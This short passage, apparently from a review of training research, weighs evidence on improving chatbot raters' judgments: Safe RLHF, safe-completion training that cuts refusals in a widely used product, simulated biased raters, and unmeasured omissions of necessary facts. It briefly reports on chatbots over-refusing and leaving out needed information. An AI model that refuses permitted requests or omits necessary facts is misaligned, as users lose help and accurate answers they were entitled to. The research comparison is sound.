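Safe RLHF has the most direct evidence on chatbot raters, because Dai and colleagues changed what real raters had to judge and then trained models on those judgments. Safe-completion training has the best evidence of reducing refusals in a widely used product, but it changes the reward, so the evidence doesn't show that anyone's ratings improved. The results for discounting biased choices are the furthest from practice, because Horter and colleagues simulated the raters' errors. Real raters may make different errors, which may be harder for an AI judge to recognise.

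Evidence on omissions is weaker still. The tests of trained chatbots counted refusals, harmful answers, bad purchases or reasoning errors, but none counted necessary facts that answers left out. Developers could count these omissions by testing a model on cases like Wu and colleagues' medical ones before and after each change.
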